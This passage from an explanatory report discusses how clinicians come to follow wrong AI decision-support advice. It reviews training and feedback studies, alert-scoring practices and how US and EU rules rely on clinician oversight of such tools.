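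To test a training course properly, researchers would randomly assign clinicians to take it before or after the experiment, then give everyone some cases with correct advice, some with wrong advice and some with none. The course would count as effective if the trained group followed less of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the correct advice.

Feedback on individual decisions might teach more than a general course, but the evidence so far is discouraging. In the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, participants learned after every case whether the AI had been right, but did not visibly improve at catching its errors. The experiment lasted one session and had no comparison group without feedback. Weeks of practice could have a different effect. Jackson and colleagues found no study that gave clinicians feedback on their performance with AI.

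Feedback from patients' outcomes can reinforce a mistake, as it did when physicians' treatment choices made an AI's wrong labels look right. Vinas and colleagues suspect that those physicians assumed the AI had already been validated. A hospital could tell staff what local testing a tool has had. However, one study in Jackson and colleagues' review found that sharing performance figures increased trust, which helps only if the tool performs as well locally.

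A useful feedback report would show each clinician how often they follow good advice and how often they follow bad advice. Penda's peer scores instead rewarded clinicians for clearing red alerts, whether or not the alerts were right. Calculating the two rates from ordinary visits would take a lot of physician time, because bad advice is rare. At the rate of unsafe red alerts in Penda's trial, physicians would have to review about 190 red alerts to find eight unsafe ones, or nearly 10,000 to find eight for each of the 52 clinicians who had the tool. Practice cases with known errors would take far less time. They should include harmful advice that fits the local guideline, or clinicians may learn to look only for foreign drug names.

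### What US and EU rules ask for

US and EU law both rely on clinicians to judge AI advice. In the United States, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, to enable the people overseeing them to stay aware of automation bias and to disregard or override the output. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that by up to a year. Neither provision limits how much wrong advice clinicians may accept. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study could review the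 passages behind every answer, and those in the 2025 trial had studied how to check AI output, yet wrong advice misled both groups.
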